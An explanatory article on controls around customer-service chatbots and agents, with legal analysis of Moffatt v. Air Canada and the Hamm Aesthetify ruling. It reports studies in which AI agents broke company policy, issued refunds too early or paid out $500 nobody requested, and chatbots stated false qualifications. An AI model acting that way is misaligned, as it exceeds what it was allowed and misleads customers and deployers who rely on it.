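# Technical controls on AI chatbot outputs: output validation, transaction limits and human review

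## How a company's chatbot answers, and where a check can be placed

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language, usually in a chat window on a website or in an app. Older chatbots pick from replies written in advance. Newer ones compose each answer using a large language model, a system that has learned from a huge body of text to continue a passage word by word. Some can also issue a refund, change a booking or place an order. A system that can take such actions through software tools is called an agent. The company that offers a chatbot or agent to its customers is called the deployer, whether or not it built the model.

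All ten of the largest US commercial banks use chatbots, though many of these chatbots are the older kind, and about 37% of the US population dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Fin, an agent that the software company Intercom sells to other businesses, resolves about two million customer issues a week for some 8,000 companies. That count comes from The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026), whose author used to work at Intercom.

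Answers composed by a chatbot are sometimes wrong, and normally no employee reads them before the customer does. Companies therefore put controls around the model. Output validation automatically checks an answer before the customer sees it. A transaction limit, set in software outside the model, caps what an agent may promise, pay or refund. In human review, a person checks an answer or action before it takes effect. Where each control can be placed depends on how the chatbot produces its answer.

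### From question to answer

An imaginary online shop has a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day, 200 of them wrong. The shop's returns page gives customers 30 days to send goods back, but a separate page on sales cuts this to 14 days for reduced items. A customer types, "I bought a coat in the sale three weeks ago. Can I still return it?" The right answer is no, because the 14 days have passed.

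The deployer has already written a prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software sends to the model with every question. It might require a polite tone, answers drawn only from the shop's documents, and no promises of refunds. Many systems also tidy up the question. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine*, the company's own description of its product, describes software that first filters out messages Fin should not handle and rewords unclear ones. The software also checks for topics, such as complaints, that the deployer has assigned a fixed procedure or a ready-made reply.

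In the next step, retrieval, software finds relevant passages in the deployer's documents and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. Typically, it has already cut the documents into short chunks and turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. It converts the question in the same way and takes the nearest chunks. Choosing how many to take is a design problem because some questions need more than others. The coat question, for example, needs two pages, and its answer depends on the less obvious one. *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the documentation search and chatbot that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs for software developers. A question about generating an access key may need a single snippet, while a comparison of two kinds of digital wallet needs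 documents on both. The paper's method ranks the candidates by distance from the question, looks for a jump in the distances and discards the candidates beyond it.

The model now has the instructions, the passages and the question in one long text, and it generates a draft. At Coinbase a fast model writes this draft, and further checks test whether it is safe, agrees with verified information and is supported by the retrieved documents. If the draft fails, a slower and more capable model writes another from the same question and passages. The search version still responds in about five seconds on average. Fin's checks are similar, and according to Intercom, if an answer fails at any stage, the system tells the customer that it cannot answer and hands over to a human. Output validation therefore takes place after an answer is generated and before the customer sees it, and the deployer has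 to decide what happens to answers that fail.

Coinbase's assistant answers questions but doesn't move money. If the shop's chatbot were an agent, the model could also produce a tool call, a short structured request such as "refund order 1182, $90", which other software receives and executes. Because the model has no direct access to the payment system, the company can apply a transaction limit between the request and its execution. Human review of an action happens at the same point, with the request waiting in a queue until an employee approves it.

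Finally, the system displays the answer and writes a log. A useful log includes the question, the retrieved passages, the draft, the result of each check and any tool calls, because people can rarely tell from the answer alone where a mistake came from.

### Wrong answers from correct documents

Suppose the chatbot replies that the coat can be returned because customers have 30 days. Both of the shop's pages were correct, but retrieval may have found the general returns page and missed the page on sales, or the model may have received both pages and produced "30 days" anyway.

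*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same distinction to an insurer's system that wrongly reports damage from a burst water heater as covered. The distinction matters because different people fix the two faults. A retrieval failure is a problem with the documents or the search, while a generation failure is a problem with the model or the prompt. The proposed test uses two scores computed from the log. Context recall measures how much of the needed information the retrieved passages contained, and faithfulness measures how closely the answer kept to them. Low recall means a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness. Good recall with low faithfulness means a generation failure. If both are good, the reference answer or the scoring is at fault, and a person should review the case. The rule identified the correct cause for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers whose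 causes were known. In live use, another model estimates the scores, so its errors carry over into the diagnosis.

In a generation failure, the model has the right text but still gets the answer wrong. One reason is that its output depends on what it learned in training as well as on the passages in the prompt. If "returns" and "30 days" appeared together in thousands of training documents, that association can outweigh one sentence about sale items. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that many errors persist even when the model answers questions about the relevant facts correctly one at a time. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, likewise found that models left relevant passages unused or overrode them with learned material. They tested small models that are now old, so the mechanism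 they describe is more useful than their percentages.

Errors also have more ordinary causes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists passages that are on topic but do not answer the question, documents that contradict each other, and a tendency for models to overlook material in the middle of a long text. Some errors are very small. A documentation assistant tested in *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) gave a network port as 6444 instead of 6443, and a price with one wrong digit would look just as plausible.

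A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates as if it were fact. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text supplied to the model, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with its training data or with reality. This distinction affects what a check can catch. Software that compares the answer with the retrieved passages can detect the contradiction if the sales page is among them. If retrieval missed that page, the software compares a 30-day answer with a 30-day policy and passes it.

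Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute much of models' tendency to guess rather than admit uncertainty to how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a wrong answer instead loses L points and "I don't know" still scores zero, the expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a mistake is four times as bad as a correct answer is good, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

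*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied that fourfold penalty to three commercial products that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which combines retrieval with a language model. In August 2026, the researchers loaded the same 1,000 documents into each product and asked it 1,000 factual questions, three times each. When the products answered, they were right 97 to 98% of the time. They differed most on 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents, which they should have declined to answer. Google's product answered in 53 of 54 attempts, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though OpenAI's product had the best main score. Many of the unsupported answers were true, because the questions concerned public facts that the models had learned in training. A model is much less likely to have learned a shop's terms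 for sale items. The researchers expect the products to fabricate answers when the information is missing from private documents, but they did not test this.

Do Rosario and colleagues also looked at wrong answers to questions that the documents did cover. For the two products that reported their sources, 98% and 100% of these wrong answers came with retrieved material attached. A citation is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

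The imaginary shop's 2% error rate is close to the rate for these products on short factual questions. The shop's volume is on the high side. Fin's totals average about 250 resolved issues per company per week, although one issue can take several answers.

### Instructions and enforced rules

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt, such as "Never offer a refund on sale items after 14 days." This makes the forbidden output less likely, but doesn't stop it if the model produces it anyway. An enforced rule is separate software that inspects the requested action and blocks it when a condition fails, whatever led the model to request it.

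*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding an outside check to AI agents in simulated airline and retail customer service. Every agent had the company's full written policy in its prompt. In half the runs, separate software also checked each action against a formal version of the policy and blocked violations, such as cancelling a booking when the customer's stated reason did not qualify. Across three leading models, the software blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 airline combinations of task and model, and in 72 of 342 retail ones. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the rate may have fallen. The typical check took less than a thousandth of a second. Because a blocked agent received the reason and could try again, the share of airline tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though the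 retail share barely changed.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect more cleanly in a smaller experiment. Its policy allowed a refund only after the customer had turned down first an extension and then a service credit. With the policy alone, agents paid the refund too early in 9 of 30 runs, but they never did so when a software guard enforced the order of steps. Some blocked agents never went on to issue a valid refund, so a guard can leave a customer's request unresolved. The researchers sell a product of this kind and tested a simulation of it, but a plain guard without their product also eliminated early refunds.

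Enforced rules also help when the prompt lacks a fact that a rule depends on, because the model cannot apply the rule without it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested requests that looked harmless but broke company policy because of information held elsewhere in the company's systems. The models in that study committed violations in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Enforcement software can look up the order date itself if it is connected to the order database.

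All of this works best on tool calls, because they have fields for an amount, a date or an order number, which ordinary sentences lack. The answer "Yes, you can still return it" triggers no payment until the customer brings back the coat, so transaction limits don't catch it. The deployer has to rely on people to check such statements, or on output validation, which must judge meaning and so makes mistakes. If an employee spent one minute on each of the shop's 10,000 daily answers, the work would fill about 21 eight-hour shifts a day, so human review has to concentrate on a small share of cases, such as large refunds or answers that a check has flagged.

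### What a wrong answer can cost

A chatbot's wrong statement can make the company liable on several legal grounds, though the details vary by country. A customer who reasonably relied on a careless statement can claim the resulting loss in negligence, as a passenger did over fare information from Air Canada's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A customer can also argue in contract that the chatbot made an offer or promise on the company's behalf, which the company must honour. Consumer and unfair-competition law forbids misleading customers by any means, and the CFPB has warned financial firms that they may be liable when their chatbots break federal consumer financial law. A person can sue for defamation if the chatbot produced a false and damaging statement about them.

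Output validation can prevent the error, as can human review when it happens early enough. This helps on every route because no false statement reaches anyone. A transaction limit restricts the size of a payment but doesn't correct the agent's judgment. In another of the tests by Stettler and colleagues, a request for a $1,200 refund was subject to a $500 cap outside the model. No refund above $500 went through in 60 runs, but in nine of them the agent paid out $500 that nobody had asked for. At the imaginary shop, 200 such mistakes in one day would cost $100,000, so a cap on each payment does little without a cap on the total.

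Logs, test results and records of human review can help show that the company took care, but they do not correct an answer or reduce a refund. They matter where liability depends on whether the deployer behaved reasonably, which is the central question in negligence. They usually matter much less in contract, because a binding promise binds even a careful company. Records can also hurt the company's case. For example, a log showing that a check flagged the coat answer and the system displayed it anyway would be useful evidence for the customer.

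## Air Canada's chatbot and the duty of reasonable care

In the most widely reported chatbot case so far, the decision does not show that Air Canada offered any such records. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on the airline's website and asked its chatbot about Air Canada's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family.

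According to the chatbot's answer, which appears in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. The policy on that page did not allow customers to apply after completing their trip.

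Moffatt bought a one-way ticket for the next day at C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home at C$845.38. Moffatt had also phoned the airline on November 11, and an employee had said the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a customer could claim it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the fare on November 17, the day before flying home, and the airline refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

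The dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a body in British Columbia that decides small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from the documents in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02. Of this, C$650.88 was damages, and the rest was interest and tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. (The decision's own figures add up to C$670.88, because two of its totals are each wrong by C$10.)

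### The five elements of the claim

Moffatt never used the term, but Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false or misleading statement that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. *Queen v. Cognos Inc*, a page from the legal research company Alexi, reproduces the five elements that the Supreme Court of Canada listed in a 1993 case about a job interview. The claimant has to prove each of the five on the balance of probabilities.

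The first element is a duty of care, which arises from a "special relationship". Rivers found such a relationship in a single sentence, because Air Canada was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. On that reasoning, almost every deployer owes a duty of care to the customers who use its chatbot. The second element, an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, was also easy to establish because the airline had admitted this and its own web page contradicted the chatbot's answer.

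The third element is negligence in making the statement. Rivers found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". Rivers supported this finding mostly by rejecting the airline's excuses, which is why lawyers have argued about it since.

Fourth, the customer must have reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers accepted that Moffatt had, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Reasonable reliance may be harder to prove against a deployer that displays a clear warning. In *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman asked whether it is still reasonable for customers to rely on an AI if they know that they are dealing with one and that AI systems make mistakes.

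Finally, the reliance must have caused a loss. Moffatt said they would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and Rivers believed this because Moffatt had looked into the discount before booking and pursued it for months afterwards. The imaginary shop's customer had already bought the coat, so a wrong "yes" could not have caused the purchase, though it might cost the customer the postage for a rejected return. A customer who got the same answer before buying would have a claim much more like Moffatt's.

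### Why the airline's two arguments failed

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, but many accounts attribute it to the airline, including the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators.

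The argument failed because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary published two days after the decision, cites a similar ruling from 1972, in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer.

Air Canada also argued that the correct policy was available on the page the chatbot linked to. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. If other courts agree, the source links that many retrieval systems put under each answer will give deployers little protection.

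The error was detectable because the chatbot's answer linked to the airline's own page, which had the correct text. Software that compared the answer with that page, or with a coded version of the fare rule, could have found the contradiction before any customer saw it. A transaction limit would have made no difference, because the chatbot made no payment and Moffatt spent the money himself.

### Missing evidence of care

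Air Canada gave the tribunal a screenshot of part of its bereavement page, but no information about what kind of chatbot it was using. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its flights, but did not supply a copy of them, so this defence failed too. It also did not produce evidence of the real bereavement fare. Rivers therefore assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the C$380 that Moffatt remembered from the phone call.

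Sookman criticises the decision for barely explaining why the airline was negligent. In Sookman's view, Air Canada might have described how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not careless. It might also have pointed to a disclaimer in the website's terms. The criticism seems fair, because Moffatt had the burden of proving negligence and Rivers inferred it largely from a wrong answer and the lack of a good explanation for it.

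Moffatt is weak support for strict liability, under which a company is liable for what its chatbot says however careful the company was. Rivers applied a standard of reasonable care and had no evidence of any care to weigh, so nobody knows whether good test records would have changed the result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) nevertheless takes Moffatt, together with a German judgment from Hamm, as a possible sign that courts are "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what chatbots on their websites say.

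It is also unclear what kind of chatbot gave the answer. Rivers defined a chatbot only as an automated system that responds to a person's prompts, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision does not make clear whether this one used AI. Outside the proceedings, an Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine that the airline had developed it before generative AI became available. Sookman's commentary, updated after that article, goes further and reports that the chatbot was not developed using AI. The spokesperson's statement does not establish this, because an older system can use AI without generating its own text.

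The difference affects what reasonable care would involve. If the chatbot picked from prepared replies, an employee probably wrote or approved the wrong one, and every customer who triggered it got the same text. Someone could have fixed the problem permanently by checking the replies once against the fare policy. When a model composes a new answer each time, a deployer can test only a sample in advance and has to check the rest as they appear.

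### What reasonable care requires

The standard of reasonable care is what an ordinary, reasonable and prudent person would do in the same circumstances, according to one of the judgments excerpted in Alexi's *Standard of care is not a perfect standard of care*. In Ryan v. Victoria (1999), quoted in Alexi's *Standard of care in negligence*, the Supreme Court of Canada said the main considerations include the likelihood and seriousness of the harm and the cost of preventing it. Courts may also look at custom and industry practice. A deployer whose chatbot gives some wrong answers could therefore still meet the standard if its controls were good enough.

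American law has a more explicit version of this weighing. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P of an accident, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

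Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it would prevent.

Suppose that 1,000 of the imaginary shop's daily answers are about refunds and that 20 of these are wrong. One in ten customers who receive a wrong answer acts on it and loses $100. The wrong answers therefore cost customers an average of $10 each, or $200 a day. The shop is considering an automatic check that costs one cent per answer. It would catch 15 of the 20 wrong answers but also flag 49 of the 980 correct ones. An employee paid $30 an hour would spend a minute on each of the 64 flagged answers and correct the wrong ones.

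| Precaution | Daily cost | Daily loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check, with a person reading flagged answers | $42 | $150 |
| A person reading all 1,000 refund answers | $500 | at most $200 |

With these invented numbers, a company would be negligent if it left out the automatic check, but not if it left out human review of every answer. The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If customers who acted on a wrong answer lost less than $28 each, even the automatic check would cost more than it saved.

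Five wrong answers a day would still reach customers, and about every two days one of them would cause a customer to lose $100. Under this test, a shop that had installed the check would not be liable to that customer in negligence, though it might still be liable in contract or under consumer law.

Rivers did not apply this test or discuss what a better chatbot would have cost. Canadian courts consider similar factors, but they don't have to put them into a formula, and they can also consider an industry's usual practice. Even in the United States, judges normally ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, without giving them a formula.

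The formula's inputs are also hard to measure. A deployer can estimate its chatbot's error rate by testing a sample of answers, but it rarely learns how many customers acted on the wrong ones, because many never complain. L includes those customers' losses too, so a company that counted only the refunds it was forced to pay would set L too low and buy too little protection.

Evidence of precautions helped the defendant in a Chinese case described in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). A user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, received wrong information about a campus and sued the company that developed and operated it. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. The company had shown that it used several layers of safeguards and displayed prominent warnings, and the user had not shown any actual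 harm. The court asked whether the company had adopted the technical measures usual in its industry, and did not require every answer to be correct. Ivy Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, advises AI providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings so that they can later prove what precautions they took.

This ruling would be less useful to an airline than to a developer. The court reasoned in part that the company could not feasibly review every answer for accuracy, because a general-purpose chatbot receives unpredictable questions on every subject. Checking answers about its own fare rules was a much smaller task for Air Canada.

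### How far other courts have to follow Moffatt

Judges in later cases don't have to follow Moffatt v. Air Canada, which Business Law Today points out is not a court decision. Air Canada still had to pay, because Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court of British Columbia. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided the case, doesn't have to follow it either. In an unrelated condominium dispute, a tribunal member described the tribunal's earlier decisions as "not binding", though persuasive.

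A decision can still have influence if its reasoning is convincing, and Moffatt's central point was already familiar law. DLA Piper describes the Hamm judgment as consistent with Moffatt, because the German court also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party. The two decisions agree on the result, but the Hamm court applied German unfair-competition law. As of June 2026, the firm was not aware of a similar decision in the United States.

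In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) found no reported South African case that tested the question. They expect South African courts to be receptive to the reasoning in Moffatt because the country's law already recognises negligent misrepresentation and prohibits misleading statements to consumers.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

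A California statute bars a version of Air Canada's first argument. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers a deployer that bought its chatbot from another company. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

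The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and cited Moffatt as its example of an attempt. The law may therefore have little practical effect. The law's sponsors, two groups that campaign for children's safety, wanted to settle the matter before technology companies could spend years litigating it.

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce instead feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it still allows. A defendant can dispute causation, for example by showing that the customer would have bought the coat whatever the chatbot said. It can argue that the harm was not foreseeable, although a deployer whose own tests show a 2% error rate would struggle to argue that a wrong answer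 was unforeseeable. It can also show that it took reasonable care, and the plaintiff still has to prove negligence where the claim depends on it.

The deployer's remaining option is comparative fault, which means showing that someone else, often the company that supplied the chatbot, was partly to blame. Kirsten Thompson, a lawyer at Dentons, told National Magazine that the supplier could respond by blaming the deployer for how it had trained the system, much as a staffing agency might blame an employer for failing to train a temporary worker. When the magazine published its article, Canadian courts had not yet decided whether an AI developer owes any duty of care to a deployer's customers, with whom it has no contract.

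## The Aesthetify chatbot and a filter added after the complaint

Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments such as Botox injections, also got its chatbot from an outside supplier. The chatbot answered questions from visitors to the company's website and let them book appointments. Aesthetify's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick" and, according to DLA Piper, star in their own reality show. Neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognised training in one field of medicine and passed an examination.

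On April 3, 2025, a user asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. When asked two follow-up questions, it said they were specialists in aesthetic medicine and in aesthetic treatments, titles that do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

According to Aesthetify, the supplier had given the chatbot only text from Aesthetify's website, which never described the directors as specialists. But the website had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the practice, some of whom had since left. The model may have attached one of those titles to the directors or relied on a general association between cosmetic doctors and specialists. Aesthetify argued that nobody could determine the cause.

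A week later, the regional consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen sent a warning letter. It demanded €260 for its costs and a signed undertaking to pay a penalty if Aesthetify repeated the statements. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. Before bringing it back, the company added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt", and a keyword filter to suppress that word in the answers. It admitted the mistake, calling it a "regrettable technical oversight", but neither signed nor paid. The organisation sued, and on May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on every point.

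### Why the answers were the company's own conduct

The German Act against Unfair Competition prohibits misleading commercial practices that could lead consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Aesthetify's main defence was that the answers were not its conduct, because the chatbot produced them autonomously from statistical calculations and no human had decided what they would be.

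The Hamm court started from a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a website that generated contracts from customers' entries. The operator was responsible for those contracts even though no employee had written them individually. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the contract software assembled paragraphs written by people, which the chatbot perhaps did not. They didn't think the difference mattered, because both companies had chosen to use their software and how to set it up.

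The court also found that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot. It reasoned that if the company could stop the false answers with a prompt instruction and a filter, it had been able to influence what the chatbot told customers all along. This doesn't show that Aesthetify could have controlled every answer, but the court didn't require that. In *A chatbot gone astray*, the law firm HÄRTING describes the test as whether the company was responsible for the tool and had sufficient influence over it.

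An online marketplace whose sellers break the law has to take only reasonable precautions. Aesthetify wanted the same standard because it had no reason to expect the false answers. The court replied that this standard applies to violations by third parties. A chatbot is not a third party, so Aesthetify had committed the violation itself and its care was irrelevant. Eckert (2026) explains in *Liability for AI* that a company is therefore responsible even if the chatbot received only accurate data. The supplier's role did not excuse Aesthetify either, because the Act makes a business answerable for its contractors.

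The judges added an alternative ground in case the standard of reasonable precautions did apply. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify knew this because it advertised its specialists. Health care companies must also meet particularly strict standards. Aesthetify should therefore have expected the question and realised that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. The repair was easy to make after the warning letter, so making it before launch would have been reasonable.

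This relies partly on hindsight, because a filter is much easier to write after a complaint has identified the forbidden word. HÄRTING points out that nobody setting up an AI assistant can foresee every response. The alternative ground is convincing for the few questions a business is almost certain to receive, such as questions about qualifications at a clinic or returns at a shop. It is less convincing for unusual questions, but the main ground applies to those too.

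Aesthetify also argued that the answers could not have influenced anyone's decision, because consumers know that chatbots make mistakes and would also look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The judges knew of no general experience showing that consumers distrust chatbots. They thought many people trust a computer's answer because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than humans, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. The court cited no research, so a company with good survey evidence might do better.

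All three questions put to the chatbot in the case were neutral. The court left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, such as one that assumes Rick is a specialist. A deployer that wants to raise this defence will need a log of the whole conversation, including the user's questions.

### An injunction without fault

The court issued an injunction ordering Aesthetify to stop making the statements. Under German unfair-competition law, an injunction requires a violation and a risk that the company will repeat it, but not fault. The consumer organisation didn't have to show that Aesthetify had been careless, or that any customer had believed the chatbot and lost money. Moffatt's claim against Air Canada depended on both carelessness and loss. The imaginary shop's automatic check lets through five wrong refund answers a day, and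 the shop might not be liable for them under the cost-benefit test for negligence, but in Germany one of them could be enough for an injunction.

Courts presume a risk of repetition once a violation has happened. The filter made a repeat less likely, but it did not remove this legal presumption. Removing it normally requires a signed undertaking backed by a penalty, because a company can remove a filter at any time, while the penalty gives it a lasting reason to keep one that works.

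Aesthetify could probably have ended the dispute by signing the undertaking and paying €260. Instead, it had to pay the €260 with interest and the costs of the lawsuit. However, an undertaking is riskier for a chatbot than for a fixed web page, because the company can't be sure of removing a false claim by deleting a sentence. The model may generate the same claim again in different words, and the company would then owe the penalty.

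The order threatens a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, so fault does matter here. A filter can therefore help legally as well as technically. If the chatbot again calls Rick a specialist, Aesthetify could show that it had tested the filter on many phrasings, monitored the answers and fixed the failures it found. A filter that looked for a single word would be much weaker evidence, because the company now knows exactly which false claim it has to prevent. The court left Aesthetify to choose how to comply, and mentioned that the doctors could even complete the specialist training.

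Several summaries get the defendant wrong. DLA Piper's headline is that the court held the doctors liable, and OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, repeats this. The organisation sued only the company, Aesthetify GmbH, and the injunction binds only the company. An earlier case about before-and-after pictures in advertising may have added to the confusion, because the same organisation sued both the company and its directors in that case, as BRANDI (2025) reported. The directors do have a personal reason to make sure the company obeys the chatbot order, because a court can impose detention of up to six months in place of the fine, which the directors would serve.

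The Hamm court gave Aesthetify permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question of who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements was new. The law firm CMS, in *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. DLA Piper reported that the case was on appeal, but CMS and Eckert mention only the permission, so it is unclear whether Aesthetify used it. To succeed on the question of responsibility, an appeal would have to defeat both the main ground and the alternative one. In the meantime, the consumer organisation can enforce the injunction if it provides €10,000 in security for each of the three banned statements.

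### Later repairs as evidence

The Hamm court used the filter Aesthetify added after the complaint to prove control and to show that the company could have acted before launch. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly to avoid discouraging companies from making repairs.

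The rule does allow a court to admit evidence of the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes them, proving ownership, control or the feasibility of precautions. Aesthetify disputed control, so an American judge could have allowed the consumer organisation to use the filter for the court's first purpose. The second is more difficult. If Aesthetify had argued that nobody could stop the chatbot from making such claims, the filter would have been admissible to show that someone could, but not to show that the company was careless to launch without one.

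An American deployer that blames an autonomous chatbot may therefore be unable to exclude evidence of the later repair. If it instead admits that it controlled the chatbot and could have added a filter, it can argue that this evidence is inadmissible and focus on whether its original precautions were reasonable. Either way, delaying the repair would be a mistake, because customers would keep receiving an answer that the company now knows is false.

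### What a keyword filter blocks and misses

A keyword filter searches a draft answer for listed words or phrases. If it finds one, it deletes the word or phrase, replaces the answer with a prepared reply or hands the conversation to an employee. The filter is cheap and almost instant, and it gives the same result every time. But whether a statement contains a particular word is only loosely connected to whether it is true.

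In Aesthetify's case, the filter would suppress both the false sentence "Rick is a Facharzt" and the true sentence "Rick is not a Facharzt", so customers couldn't get a direct answer about the directors' qualifications. It would also suppress true statements about any real specialists at the practice. This may be acceptable for a small clinic, since the prepared reply can link to a page listing each doctor's qualifications.

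Spelling can also defeat the filter. The German plural of "Facharzt" is "Fachärzte", with an ä in place of the second a. All three false answers used the plural, so a filter for the exact string "Facharzt" would have missed them. Aesthetify's filter presumably covered other forms of the word, because the court accepted that the chatbot could no longer make the statements. A tester would still want to try the plural, the feminine forms, common misspellings and English.

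A description can be misleading without the word "Facharzt". Eibl and Schulenburg's article on medical titles discusses a December 2025 ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt, which found it misleading for a general practitioner to advertise as an "Arzt für ästhetische Medizin" (doctor for aesthetic medicine). Aesthetify's chatbot could generate the same phrase about Rick and Nick, and the filter would not block it. Adding the phrase to the filter's list would still not catch "an experienced specialist" or "a fully qualified plastic surgeon". German courts generally apply an injunction to later statements that are the same in substance, so a new phrasing may still break the order.

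The imaginary shop would have more trouble with a keyword filter, because the words in its wrong answers are also common in correct ones. Suppose the filter blocks every answer containing "30 days" to stop the chatbot from applying the ordinary returns period to sale items. Of the shop's 1,000 daily refund answers, 300 correct ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones contain the phrase. The filter blocks 25 correct answers for every wrong one and misses the other eight wrong answers, including "Yes, you can still return it".

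Keyword filters work best on terms the chatbot should almost never use, such as the name of a discontinued product. They are also useful on the day a complaint arrives, while the company works on something better.

### Classifiers that restrict a chatbot's subjects

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. Unlike a keyword filter, it can respond to the meaning of a message, so it can recognise a question about a doctor's qualifications however the customer phrases it. A deployer can use a classifier to keep a chatbot to chosen subjects. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Uber uses for several of its AI agents.

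The system checks the customer's message before the agent receives it and the agent's answer before the customer sees it. For each check, the classifier receives an allowlist, which describes what it should allow, and optionally a blocklist, which describes what it should reject. It then outputs one word, "allow" or "block". The lists describe kinds of request in ordinary language, such as asking about a payment, so they don't have to include every possible wording. The same classifier can serve many agents, each with its own lists.

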